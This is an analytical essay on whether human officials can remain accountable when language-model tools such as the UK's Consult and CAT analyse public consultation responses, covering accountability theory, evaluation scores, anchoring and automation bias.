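# Accountability in AI-assisted civic processes: can human experts remain finally responsible?

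## Civic processes that use AI, and what accountability means

A civic process is a procedure through which the public takes part in a public decision. Examples include consultations, citizens' assemblies and rounds of public comment on draft policies. Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly large language models, for reading, summarising and drafting in these processes, and they usually assure people that a human expert remains responsible for the result. *AI & Democracy* (Nahr, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), written for Make.org and ifok, two organisations that run participation exercises, gives a typical version of this assurance. It recommends that final decisions stay with humans, or at least that a human stay in the loop, "to ensure accountability". This recommendation depends on two separate assumptions, that the human involved can control the output and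 that they will have to answer for it.

### Where AI enters

In a public consultation, a government department or other authority (the commissioning body) publishes questions and invites anyone to reply. Most of the work is in analysing the free-text replies. An analyst lists the recurring points (theme generation), then assigns each response to one or more of these themes (theme mapping). An AI tool can do both and write a summary with counts. The tool's supplier may be a company or a team inside government. The analyst or a policy official checks the output, the official writes the advice, and a minister or council decides. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI-enabled analysis helped the city work through more than 4,000 long responses on a contested land-use question.

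A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually selected by lottery, who deliberate on a public question. ifok and its partners have run ten of the European Citizens' Panels, which bring together people from all 27 EU member states to learn about a topic, discuss it in small groups and plenary sessions, and write recommendations for the European Commission. In these discussions, AI can translate, caption speech, put technical documents into plain language, and group or summarise what people have said. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds moderation to these uses. Some tools work with much larger groups, such as Polis, an open-source program that maps clusters of agreement among thousands of participants. In a mini-public, the facilitator runs the discussion and works most closely with the AI, but may have only seconds to notice a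 mistranslation. Participants can also object if they see the output.

Before a government publishes a draft policy for comment, an official may use a language model to summarise evidence, compare options or write passages. A senior official or minister approves the text, the public comments on it, and an AI tool may then sort the comments, as in other consultations. An error at the drafting stage therefore affects what people get to comment on. Outside readers may well catch a false figure, but they are less likely to notice an option the model left out.

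### A dropped objection

A hypothetical case from Weinberg helps distinguish the kinds of responsibility. Ten thousand people comment on a new transit plan, and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool puts their concern under a general category such as "community impact", or leaves it out.

Suppose an official in the transport department reads the summary, finds it clear and plausible, and signs it off. Sign-off is the recorded act of approving an output and adopting it as one's own or one's organisation's. The minister then approves the plan based on the summary. A year later the new routes leave the neighbourhood without a bus, and the residents point out that they had warned this would happen.

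### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that "accountability" had become a loose word of praise for good government, and proposed a narrower use. He defined it as a relationship between an actor (an official or a whole organisation) and a forum to which the actor owes an account (such as a parliament, court, audit office or superior). The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

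In the transit case the steps might go as follows. A parliamentary committee requires the department to explain how it produced the summary and why it relied on it. The committee asks how many responses mentioned the neighbourhood and whether anyone compared them with the summary, and it forms a view of the answers. Then something may follow: a fresh consultation, a change to the plan, a reprimand, or a bad week in the newspapers. (Bovens groups judgement with consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, groups it with questioning, and little turns on the difference.)

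Accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none occur. For Bovens, this distinguishes it from merely volunteering information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman or audit office often has no power to punish anyone, but it can expose a failure to parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the agency.

The definition excludes two things that people often call accountability. The first is transparency. *Consult* (2025), a record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published about its consultation tool, names a senior responsible owner and the underlying model. A forum can use such a record, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to answer questions. The record also states that the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, which leaves complaints to each department that uses it.

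The other is participation. People respond to a consultation before the decision, whereas an account comes afterwards, and responding gives them no power to demand a justification. So the 200 residents did not hold anybody to account by writing in. They might do so later, for example through a residents' association. Bovens calls this social accountability, but doubts that it is always accountability in the full sense, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing.

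An actor usually faces several forums at once, each with different questions. A court will ask whether the department acted lawfully. An auditor may ask whether the tool was worth the money, a professional body may ask whether the analyst met professional standards, and parliament may ask about almost anything. Forums also have to choose whom to hold accountable. Bovens distinguishes four strategies: a forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call its head to answer for everyone below, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers individual judgement the most adequate morally, because it keeps blame in proportion to what each person did. However, establishing what each person did is hard work. A signature gives the forum a name without that investigation, but the signatory may have contributed little to the error.

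### Other things called responsibility

Accountability in this sense is easy to confuse with four other things.

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. Anything that helped bring about the loss of the objection is causally responsible for it, including the model's grouping of the comments, the supplier's instructions to the model, perhaps an analyst's request for a short list of themes, and the official's signature. Machines can be causes in this sense, as can natural events such as the weather.

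The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called responsibility for a task "role-responsibility." An official assigned to check a summary has this responsibility from the start, whether or not anything later goes wrong. The official can check carefully and still let a bad summary through.

Moral blame also requires control and knowledge, according to the common analysis set out in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on the philosophy of criminal law. If a child runs into me and I stumble into your vase, I have helped to break it, but I am not to blame, because I had no control over what happened. The same holds if I could not have known that the vase was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a third condition that most accounts share, which is that the person must have been free to act otherwise. In the transit case, then,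 an official who had the responses and a free afternoon but did not look at them is in a different moral position from one who received only the summary and an hour's notice.

Legal liability means exposure to a penalty or a duty to compensate, and the law can make it broader or narrower than blame. The article on criminal law mentions a water pollution offence that a person could commit unknowingly and a criminal damage offence that does not cover mere carelessness. Liability may also fall on the department as a body. Bovens notes that most Western legal systems let a court proceed against an organisation without first establishing which official did what.

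Accountability is closest to what *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls answerability. If I drive into your parked car, you can expect me to explain myself before you decide whether to blame me. I may have a justification (I swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed although I maintain the car properly). Either may clear me of blame, but I still have to answer for the collision, and I do that by giving the explanation.

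Under the UK's Food Safety Act 1990, as the article describes it, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food must answer for the sale without any prior proof of fault, but avoids conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. The same approach could apply to the official. They would have to account for the missing objection because they signed the summary, but could avoid blame by giving a good enough account of how they checked it. This seems a fairer reading of "remains responsible" than automatic guilt, but it works only if the official had a real opportunity to take precautions.

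### Approving and supervising

"Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person reviews or approves an AI output before it takes effect, but many people use the term more loosely. *Humanwashing (2026)* quotes a definition that requires only human input "at some level" of the process, and criticizes it as too vague to mean much in practice.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a clearer distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. It compares the person to a gate if nothing comes out until they approve it, and to a switch if the system proceeds by default but they can stop it or change its output. It reserves the term human-on-the-loop for the second arrangement. An official who must sign a summary before the department publishes it is a gate, however routine the signing becomes. A facilitator who watches a live machine translation and can interrupt it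 is a switch.

Supervision of the switch kind can also happen before or after a run. An analyst who audits a sample of theme mappings each month can improve the next run but cannot fix a summary that has already gone to the minister. A department can also set limits beforehand, such as requiring the tool to list separately any point that more than fifty people make. That rule would have got the 200 people's point listed, provided the tool recognised that their comments made the same point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* uses a further term, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. People in that position learn of harm to individuals late.

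The official's role depends on what counts as the process. The official in the transport department is a gate for the summary, but may be at most a switch for the 10,000 separate assignments of comments to themes, and possibly has no role in them. In *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), the UK government's announcement of Consult, ministers promised to keep experts "in the loop throughout" and also said that officials would soon stop reading every response to major consultations. These statements are consistent if the loop consists of reviewing the themes and the sorted results on a dashboard, but a respondent might reasonably have understood the promise differently.

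Neither position guarantees oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. By that standard, a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement is not overseeing the system, as Baum and Laux also conclude. They see a further difficulty when one person both approves the outputs and oversees the system, because that person is then checking a process they are part of. Officials who sign off AI summaries will often be in this position.

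### Control, knowledge and answerability

The claim that a human expert remains finally responsible can be tested only if it means that a particular person can change the result, can know enough to judge it, and can be required to answer for it. Otherwise, an organisation can make the claim nominally true by writing a name on a form.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose conditions similar to those of control and knowledge in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. On their account, having the first three amounts to being morally responsible. They treat accountability separately, as a feature of the overseer's surroundings that may make the overseer more careful, or may make them reluctant to override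 the system if every override requires a written report.

**Control.** The official must be able to restore the missing objection, send the summary back or delay publication, and the correction must appear in the advice the minister reads. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An "edit" button is a pseudo-option if the report has already gone to the printer. One way to test for control is to ask whether any official has ever refused to sign, and what happens when one does.

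**Knowledge.** The official must know enough to recognise a bad summary. Omissions are hard to spot because a summary that leaves out an objection can read just as well as one that includes it. The official therefore needs the responses themselves, or some other way to find what is missing. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 comments would include the neighbourhood's concern twice on average, but would miss it entirely about 13% of the time. A commissioning body could test whether the official knows enough by planting a known error in a summary and seeing whether they find it.

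The test for answerability is Bovens's definition, which requires an identifiable forum, an obligation to explain, an opportunity for questions and judgement, and possible consequences. A general sense of responsibility does not meet this test, nor does a name in a published record that no forum ever examines.

Control and knowledge come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. A person can also meet some of the conditions but not others. A supplier's engineer may be able to change how the tool groups comments, and may understand why it loses rare ones, yet not have to answer to any public forum. The residents know what they wrote but cannot edit the summary.

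The official who signs off on a decision may be answerable for it without controlling or understanding the system behind it. *Society-in-the-Loop (2017)* lists having an accountable entity if the system goes wrong as one reason for putting a human in the loop, and a person can serve that purpose without understanding the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the danger as giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". *The Ineliminable Anchor (2026)* argues that some decisions need a final human sign-off, and that the signer must be able to exercise control, not merely be designated.

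People in public life, such as ministers, often answer for things they neither controlled nor knew about. But a minister answering to parliament can question senior officials, who can question their staff, until they reach someone who did the work and can explain why they did it that way. A language model can generate a paragraph that looks like such an explanation, but it has no obligation to any forum and cannot face consequences, so the reviewer is the last person who can be questioned. A reviewer who could not change the summary, or could not tell what was missing from it, can honestly say only that they signed what they were given. If nobody else can fairly be blamed either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

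## How officials check AI analysis of consultation responses

How much a reviewer can know before signing depends on what the software shows them and lets them change. UK government teams have described two tools in enough detail to follow this. The Incubator for AI, a central government team, builds Consult for other departments. The Department for Transport (DfT) developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In both cases, the tool generates themes, officials review them, the tool maps the themes to the responses, and then officials write the report.

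### What the reviewer sees at each step

Officials take no part in generating the themes. DSIT says that in Consult, a language model classifies each response as for or against the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges duplicates and rewords the rest in neutral terms. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce themes such as "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper".

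CAT runs the same responses through language models several times in shuffled order, as if several analysts had read them independently, and then merges the resulting lists. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also describes a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few respondents made but that may matter for policy. If CAT had analysed the transit consultation, the worry about the immigrant neighbourhood should have appeared on that list.

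Officials become involved at the theme review. Consult's first live trial was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of the trial for the Incubator, describes how four policy officials reviewed the themes. For each question, the officials saw a proposed list, the longer list the tool had condensed it from, and three example responses per theme (ten, after they asked for more). They could ask to merge, split, rename or add themes. For instance, they had a theme about "all protected characteristics" split so that each characteristic had its own theme. An AI engineer made the changes, and the group repeated the review until everyone agreed, at which point the list was final.

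Examples a tool picks to illustrate a theme can reassure an official that the theme is real, but they do little to help find missing themes. The Department for Transport therefore has CAT's users read a random sample of responses alongside the list of themes. Users can then drop, reword, merge, split or add themes, and they write a comment justifying each one in the final set. They can also trace a merged theme back to the separate passes that produced it. Fifteen users answered a survey about the process. Their estimates of the time it took averaged 160 minutes per 100 responses and ranged from 45 minutes to five hours.

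The next step is theme mapping. In Consult's trials, the reviewer saw one response at a time beside a list of themes, with the tool's choices already ticked. The reviewer changed any ticks they disagreed with and saved the result. In ordinary use, officials get a dashboard where they can search the sorted responses. CAT uses several model runs to check whether a response mentions a theme, and assigns the theme if a majority of runs identify it. Officials then receive a dataset with every response labelled and a percentage for each theme. They may check the labels, but CAT's procedure does not require it.

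The Department for Transport counts report writing as a further human check, because the officials who write the report read responses to choose quotations. But an official looking for a quotation about "bus reliability" will read the responses that the tool has filed under that theme. They may well notice one that does not belong there, but they have no reason to come across one that the tool wrongly left out.

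### How many responses to read

CAT includes a calculator for the size of the random sample. The user enters the number of responses, the number of main themes they expect, the smallest share of responses in which a main theme would appear, and the most themes one response could contain. The calculator gives the number of responses to read to be about 95% confident of seeing every main theme at least once. The department derived the calculator from 200,000 simulated consultations. For 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, with a minimum share of 5% and at most five themes per response, the sample size is 120.

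A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. If 5% of responses mention a theme, the chance that none of 120 randomly chosen responses mentions it is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%.

The calculator gives only a starting point. If users find themes that CAT missed, they should keep reading until further responses reveal no new themes, a point social researchers call saturation. For consultations with fewer than 50 responses, the department had users read every response.

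The department acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the 5% floor. The neighbourhood's concern in the transit case, at 2% of comments, falls below that floor, and a sample of 120 would miss the concern about 9% of the time. The sample would miss a point made by only 20 of the 10,000 people almost 80% of the time. Officials rely on CAT's list of golden insights for points that rare, and reading a sample is a poor way to find what the list omits.

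### The F1 score

The evaluations of both tools report their results mainly as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose the tool gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer decides that the right answer is A, B and C. Everything the tool assigned was correct, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three correct themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low:

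F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The evaluators calculate this for each response and average the results, so a long response with many themes counts no more than a short one.

The score treats the human's answer as correct, which is reasonable when the human has worked independently. In Consult's trials, however, the reviewer started from the tool's own ticks, so a reviewer who saved every response without reading it would have given Consult a perfect score.

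### The Scottish trial

There is good evidence that the Scottish reviewers did not do this. Six officials divided the responses among them and checked every mapping. Their median time was only 23 seconds per response, but they spent longer on longer responses. Those they finished in under five seconds averaged 12 words, and those that took over a minute averaged 138. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In the rest, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. Consult's F1 score was 0.76.

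Makinson and colleagues give more weight to the ranking of themes than to individual labels, since officials care more about which points came up most often than about exact counts. They describe Consult's rankings as near-identical to the reviewers'. On most questions, themes moved by an average of about one place or less, although on four of the six, one theme moved four or five places. In their example question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B led with 329 and A had 250. An official relying on the uncorrected figures would have told the minister that the most common theme was A rather than B.

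The use of the label "Other" is more relevant to whether a dropped objection would be noticed. This label meant that a response made a relevant point that no theme on the list covered. Reviewers used it 793 times and Consult 47 times. Some of this difference arose because reviewers used "Other" to collect negative responses or overlooked a suitable theme on the list. But in about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none. Consult rarely flagged points that did not fit the final list of themes, so a point omitted at the theme review was likely to stay omitted.

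That made the theme review the most important check, and officials found it the hardest part of the work. It took longer than they had planned, each round was as difficult as the last, and every change produced another set of documents to track. They also worried about getting the themes perfect, because they could not change them after sign-off. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations.

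The reviewers thought they should have trusted the tool's original themes more, and they advised other departments to avoid making too many changes, because many of the responses they had labelled "Other" fitted a theme on the long list. But the long list dates from before the tool's final condensing step, so the tool itself may have lost some of those themes. This supports showing officials the long list at least as much as it supports trusting the short one, and the Incubator has since changed Consult so that policy teams choose their themes from a long list. The Scottish officials had also checked every response before they came to this view, and officials who later receive their advice will not have done that checking.

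### Comparing Consult with people

An F1 score of 0.76 is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. In an early test that DSIT recorded, two policy advisers mapped themes to the same 600 responses and gave the same answer only 62% of the time. A senior adviser then supplied what they considered the correct answers. Consult matched these answers 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70% and 73% of the time. The advisers also made procedural mistakes in about 2.5% of cases, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult made no such mistakes.

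A later evaluation of Consult used evidence submitted to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release from October 2025, gives Consult F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The release leads with a more dramatic comparison, in which Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The F1 scores are the fairer comparison, because the 83% counts a match with either group, while each group could match only the other.

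According to the release, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample. In its own summary of responses, the Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that over 48,000 of the 50,114 responses came through four organisations' campaigns, and that its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. People who answered the online questionnaire had less assurance that an official would read their answers.

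The largest published test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), on a consultation about health and disability benefits. It involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to individual questions. In one phase, two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the other phase, one reviewer checked each of about 70,000 responses, and Consult's F1 score against the reviewers was 0.816. The Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

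The design does not quite support this conclusion, because the reviewers in both phases started from Consult's ticks. Each reviewer's final ticks differ from Consult's only by that reviewer's changes, but two reviewers' ticks can differ by both sets of changes. Unless the reviewers mostly make the same corrections, each will agree more with Consult than with the other reviewer, however good or bad Consult's ticks were. A fair test of whether Consult matches people as well as people match each other would need at least some reviewers who started with empty boxes.

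DWP's results for campaign responses are another reason for caution. When pairs of reviewers checked Consult's work on these responses, it scored 0.42 and 0.46 against them, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, a single reviewer checked 500 responses to each of the same three questions, and Consult's score rose to 0.86. A score that nearly doubles between two checks of the same kind of material must depend heavily on who is reviewing or on how clear the list of themes is, although the Incubator found the rise encouraging.

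### CAT's blind and live results

The Department for Transport ran a blind comparison in which researchers and crowd-workers analysed responses without seeing CAT's output, and CAT had no access to their analysis. In the department's live pilots, however, officials started with CAT's output and corrected it.

| | Blind comparison | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What the human started from | The responses alone | CAT's output and the responses |
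| Theme generation: questions | 11 | 32 |
| Theme generation: reference list | 165 themes that people wrote | 480 themes, from CAT's list after officials' changes |
| Theme recall | 75% | 90% |
| Theme precision | 50% | 91% |
| Theme mapping: material | About 9,100 responses, 11 questions | 720 responses, 7 questions |
| Theme mapping: themes in use | Themes that people wrote | CAT's themes after officials' changes |
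| Mapping F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Theme recall here is the share of the themes on the human list that CAT also produced. Working alone, it found 124 of 165.

The live scores may have been higher because the officials had already seen CAT's answer. People tend to stay close to whatever starting point they see (anchoring), and they sometimes accept a machine's output that their own judgement should have led them to reject (automation bias). The department acknowledges the risk of anchoring in its live data. The two tests also differed in several other ways that could explain the higher scores.

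One difference is that paid crowd-workers labelled the data for eight of the 11 blind questions, and they often disagreed with each other. Their labels served as the answer key, and an unreliable key lowers any tool's score. On the three questions that DfT's own researchers labelled, CAT's mapping F1 averaged 0.82, which narrows the gap with the live pilots from 0.18 to 0.11.

Another difference is that CAT applied themes written by people in the blind mapping test and themes it had largely written itself in the live pilots. Its own wording may be easier for it to apply. The department also upgraded the models during the pilots, and it counted matching themes differently, using a language model as judge in the blind test and officials' edits in the live pilots. Using officials' edits probably lowered CAT's results, because the department counted a theme as wrong even if officials had changed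 only its title.

One consultation, a call for ideas on an Integrated National Transport Strategy, appears in both tests, which allows a closer comparison. On three of its questions CAT's blind recall averaged 75%, and over 19 questions in the live pilot it was 84%. Precision rose much further, from 60% to 89%. In other words, people working alone did not write down many of the themes that officials kept when they found them on CAT's list. Some of these were probably good themes that the people working alone had overlooked or thought too minor. Officials may have kept others simply because they were there. The scores look the same either way. (The comparison is still imperfect, since the blind test used 200 responses per question and the live pilot about 2,300.)

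For mapping, the best evidence comes from Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On one question from the transport strategy, two DfT researchers labelled responses separately and without seeing CAT's answers. Their kappa with each other was 0.77, and CAT's kappa with the human labels was 0.60. On a live question from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.75, while CAT's was 0.92 with a human reviewer who was correcting its answers. Anchoring on CAT's answers would produce this pattern. However, each comparison used only 50 responses, and CAT also agreed with crowd-workers slightly more than they agreed with each other on all eight questions they labelled, where anchoring was not possible.

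The same effect may have occurred between two humans. To save time on the other two blind questions from the transport strategy, the DfT researchers each labelled one question and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Their agreement score was 0.99. If this is a kappa, it is far above the 0.77 they reached when working separately. If it is raw agreement, the comparable figure is 0.97, so there is hardly any effect.

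Seeing CAT's answers first probably explains part of the difference between the blind and live results, but these data cannot show how much. The department could measure this by giving officials the same responses and themes and randomly assigning each official to see either CAT's ticks or empty boxes.

The uncertainty matters most for missing themes. CAT working alone missed about a quarter of the themes that people found, yet officials in the live pilots added only about a tenth of the themes on their final lists. CAT may have done better on the live material, or officials may have failed to notice some of the themes it missed. The department says that with human review the chance of finding all the main themes approaches 100%, but the live pilots cannot confirm this, because the list that officials approved was assumed to be complete.

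This problem is worse for golden insights. In the driving-test consultation, which averaged 25,600 responses per question, CAT's recall for these rare points was 100%, meaning officials added none. If 20 people had made a point that CAT missed, a random sample of 120 responses would have had about a 9% chance of including any of those 20 people's responses.

### Why checking the mapping is optional

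DfT requires officials to review CAT's themes but lets them decide whether to formally check its mapping of responses to themes. One reason is that people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of responses that mention a theme does not show how common that view is among the public. Another is that a common point is not necessarily a more important one. DfT's internal guidance already tells analysts to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", partly because human analysts make labelling errors too. If the exact numbers matter little, officials' time is better spent checking that the list has the right themes and then interpreting the results.

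Errors in the list of themes are also harder to recover from, because if a theme is missing, even accurate mapping won't count the people who raised it. The department mentions a 2024 experiment, by a team that included several of CAT's developers, in which language models both generated the themes and mapped responses to them. The best F1 score against a fully human analysis was 0.45. The blind mapping score of 0.75 therefore measures how CAT performs with a good list, and a bad list could make the final result much worse.

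Checking every response would also take a long time. The six driving-test questions received about 154,000 short responses in total, and checking them all at 15 seconds each would take an official about 640 hours. The department estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and a full check would use up much of that saving.

This is a good reason not to check every label, but a weaker reason not to check a sample. In the driving-test pilot, researchers reviewed 100 responses for each of six questions, which would take ten hours even at a minute each. In Scotland, the errors were concentrated in a few themes. On the question described above, more than half of the removals were of theme A, and about a third of the additions were of theme B. A sample of 100 responses would have a good chance of exposing errors like these, and officials could then reword the theme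 and run the mapping again.

The department also relies on confidence intervals to warn readers that the percentages are uncertain. CAT calculates these by repeatedly resampling the responses it has already labelled, so they show how much a percentage might vary with a different set of respondents, but not how much it would change if wrong labels were corrected. With 25,600 responses, a theme at 10% would have an interval of about 0.4 percentage points either side, even if CAT had wrongly assigned that theme to hundreds of people. The department had hoped to find doubtful labels by using the model's confidence, but this was almost total for every label, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

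Mapping errors would be more serious if they mainly affected particular groups. The department found no systematic difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. But it tested only three questions, and its respondents, drawn from an online panel, included only seven people without formal qualifications and 11 aged 70 or over. The Incubator had much more data on disability in the DWP consultation, where Consult's F1 score was nearly the same for disabled respondents (0.819) as for others (0.815).

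Before the department developed CAT, it held interviews and workshops on the use of AI in consultations, and published the findings in 2023. Participants were generally comfortable with using AI this way. They worried that it might misread responses in poor English, but thought that human analysts might do so too. They were satisfied with the level of human oversight because people would still write the final consultation response. These findings give some support to the department's division of labour, but writing the response is a different safeguard from checking the analysis behind it, because a well-written response can still rely on a wrong count.

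In Baum and Laux's terms, an official who skips the optional check is a gate for CAT's themes but neither a gate nor a switch for the mapping. The only sentence under the heading "Accountability" in the department's evaluation is that the human decision-maker remains accountable for any policy decisions that follow a consultation. This does not settle who would have to explain a wrong count. The official who approved the themes could reasonably reply that the department's procedure did not require them to check the labels.

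### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Consult is still in a pilot phase. Ten departments have used it on 38 live consultations since the pilot began, according to the *innovation and prototyping* page of the UK government's roadmap for digital government. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand already exceeds capacity, and DSIT opened a waitlist in July.

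*Building better government*, the Incubator for AI's web page about its tools, reports that Consult has "consistently matched human performance" in evaluations. The Incubator's *Site Map* lists evaluations of four consultations, so most of the 38 have no published comparison with human reviewers. Officials will also read less than they did in Scotland if the UK government keeps to its plan to stop checking every response to major consultations. DSIT's record of the tool mentions unresolved legal concerns about the need for officials to read and properly consider all responses.

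By the time of its 2025 evaluation, the Department for Transport had used CAT to analyse about 200,000 responses in four live exercises. In a fifth, on the future of the railways, officials analysed the responses by hand and used CAT's themes only as a cross-check. This saves much less time, but it avoids anchoring because officials identify themes themselves before they see the tool's. The department also planned to look at ways to direct reviewers to doubtful labels, and was testing whether someone could write a consultation response that manipulates the model's analysis.

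Councils are trying a separate tool for local plans, the documents that set out where and how an area may develop. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, which summarises comments and tags them to the policies they concern. In the first trial, it cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, describes a second stage with five more planning authorities, which reported efficiency gains of around 90%. That figure covers only part of the work, and some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable.

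Officers also found errors. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some early thematic reports did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from those that few had. The ministry advises councils to treat the output as a very good first draft and to plan time for officers to check it.

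Greater Cambridge also let respondents opt out of AI summarising, an option that neither Consult's nor CAT's evaluators describe. About 5% of respondents to its latest local plan consultation opted out, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

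## Why human reviewers miss errors made by AI

The officials who reviewed CAT's themes in the live pilots may not have noticed that some were missing. Research in aviation, medicine and public administration suggests several reasons why capable reviewers might approve a wrong output even when they have the original material and can make corrections. These causes need different remedies. Officials who trust a summary too much will not necessarily check it more closely if they are given more time, and warning them about over-trust does little if they have two hours to check 5,000 responses.

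### Trusting the machine and starting from its answer

Psychologists divide the errors that automation bias causes into commission errors and omission errors. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, such as when an official approves a wrong theme label even though the response is on the screen. They make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, such as when an official never asks about the immigrant neighbourhood's buses because they were missing from the summary.

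The usual explanation is that reviewers have limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), whose work *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that people over-rely on automation because of how they divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to those a machine seems to have covered. Automation bias is therefore hard to cure by telling people to be careful, because checking the machine's work more closely leaves less attention for their other tasks.

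*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists. The 27 participants sorted 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that they believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, but even very experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

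Anchoring can produce the same result without any special trust in machines, because people anchor on the first answer they see, whoever supplied it. Reviewers could write down their own answer first, and some experiments have found that this improves decisions. However, *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The overall scores may hide a difference between the two orders in how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answers, which is what matters for review.

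Explaining the AI's recommendations to reviewers is another popular remedy, but it has weaker support. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

### Rare errors, short deadlines and extra work

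A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 outputs has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Some loss of vigilance is therefore sensible, since careful checking takes the same effort whether or not there is anything to find. It becomes a problem when the reviewer underestimates the error rate.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) studies error checking with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts based on company financial statements and could look up the original figures one line at a time. In 40 paired comparisons, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft when told that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true figure was 30%. In a separate test on drafts with planted errors, it caught none without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A language model is a poor substitute for a tired official, but the first result suggests that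 a reassuring figure can reduce checking even when the reviewer isn't bored.

An official who has read that Consult matches human performance may reasonably decide to check less. The Scottish reviewers kept finding labels to change, which reminded them to stay alert. Reviewers of a more accurate tool will not have that constant reminder.

Time pressure makes matters worse by limiting how much of the original a reviewer can read. It also seems to strengthen anchoring. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues that found people stay closer to an AI's answer when they have less time to decide.

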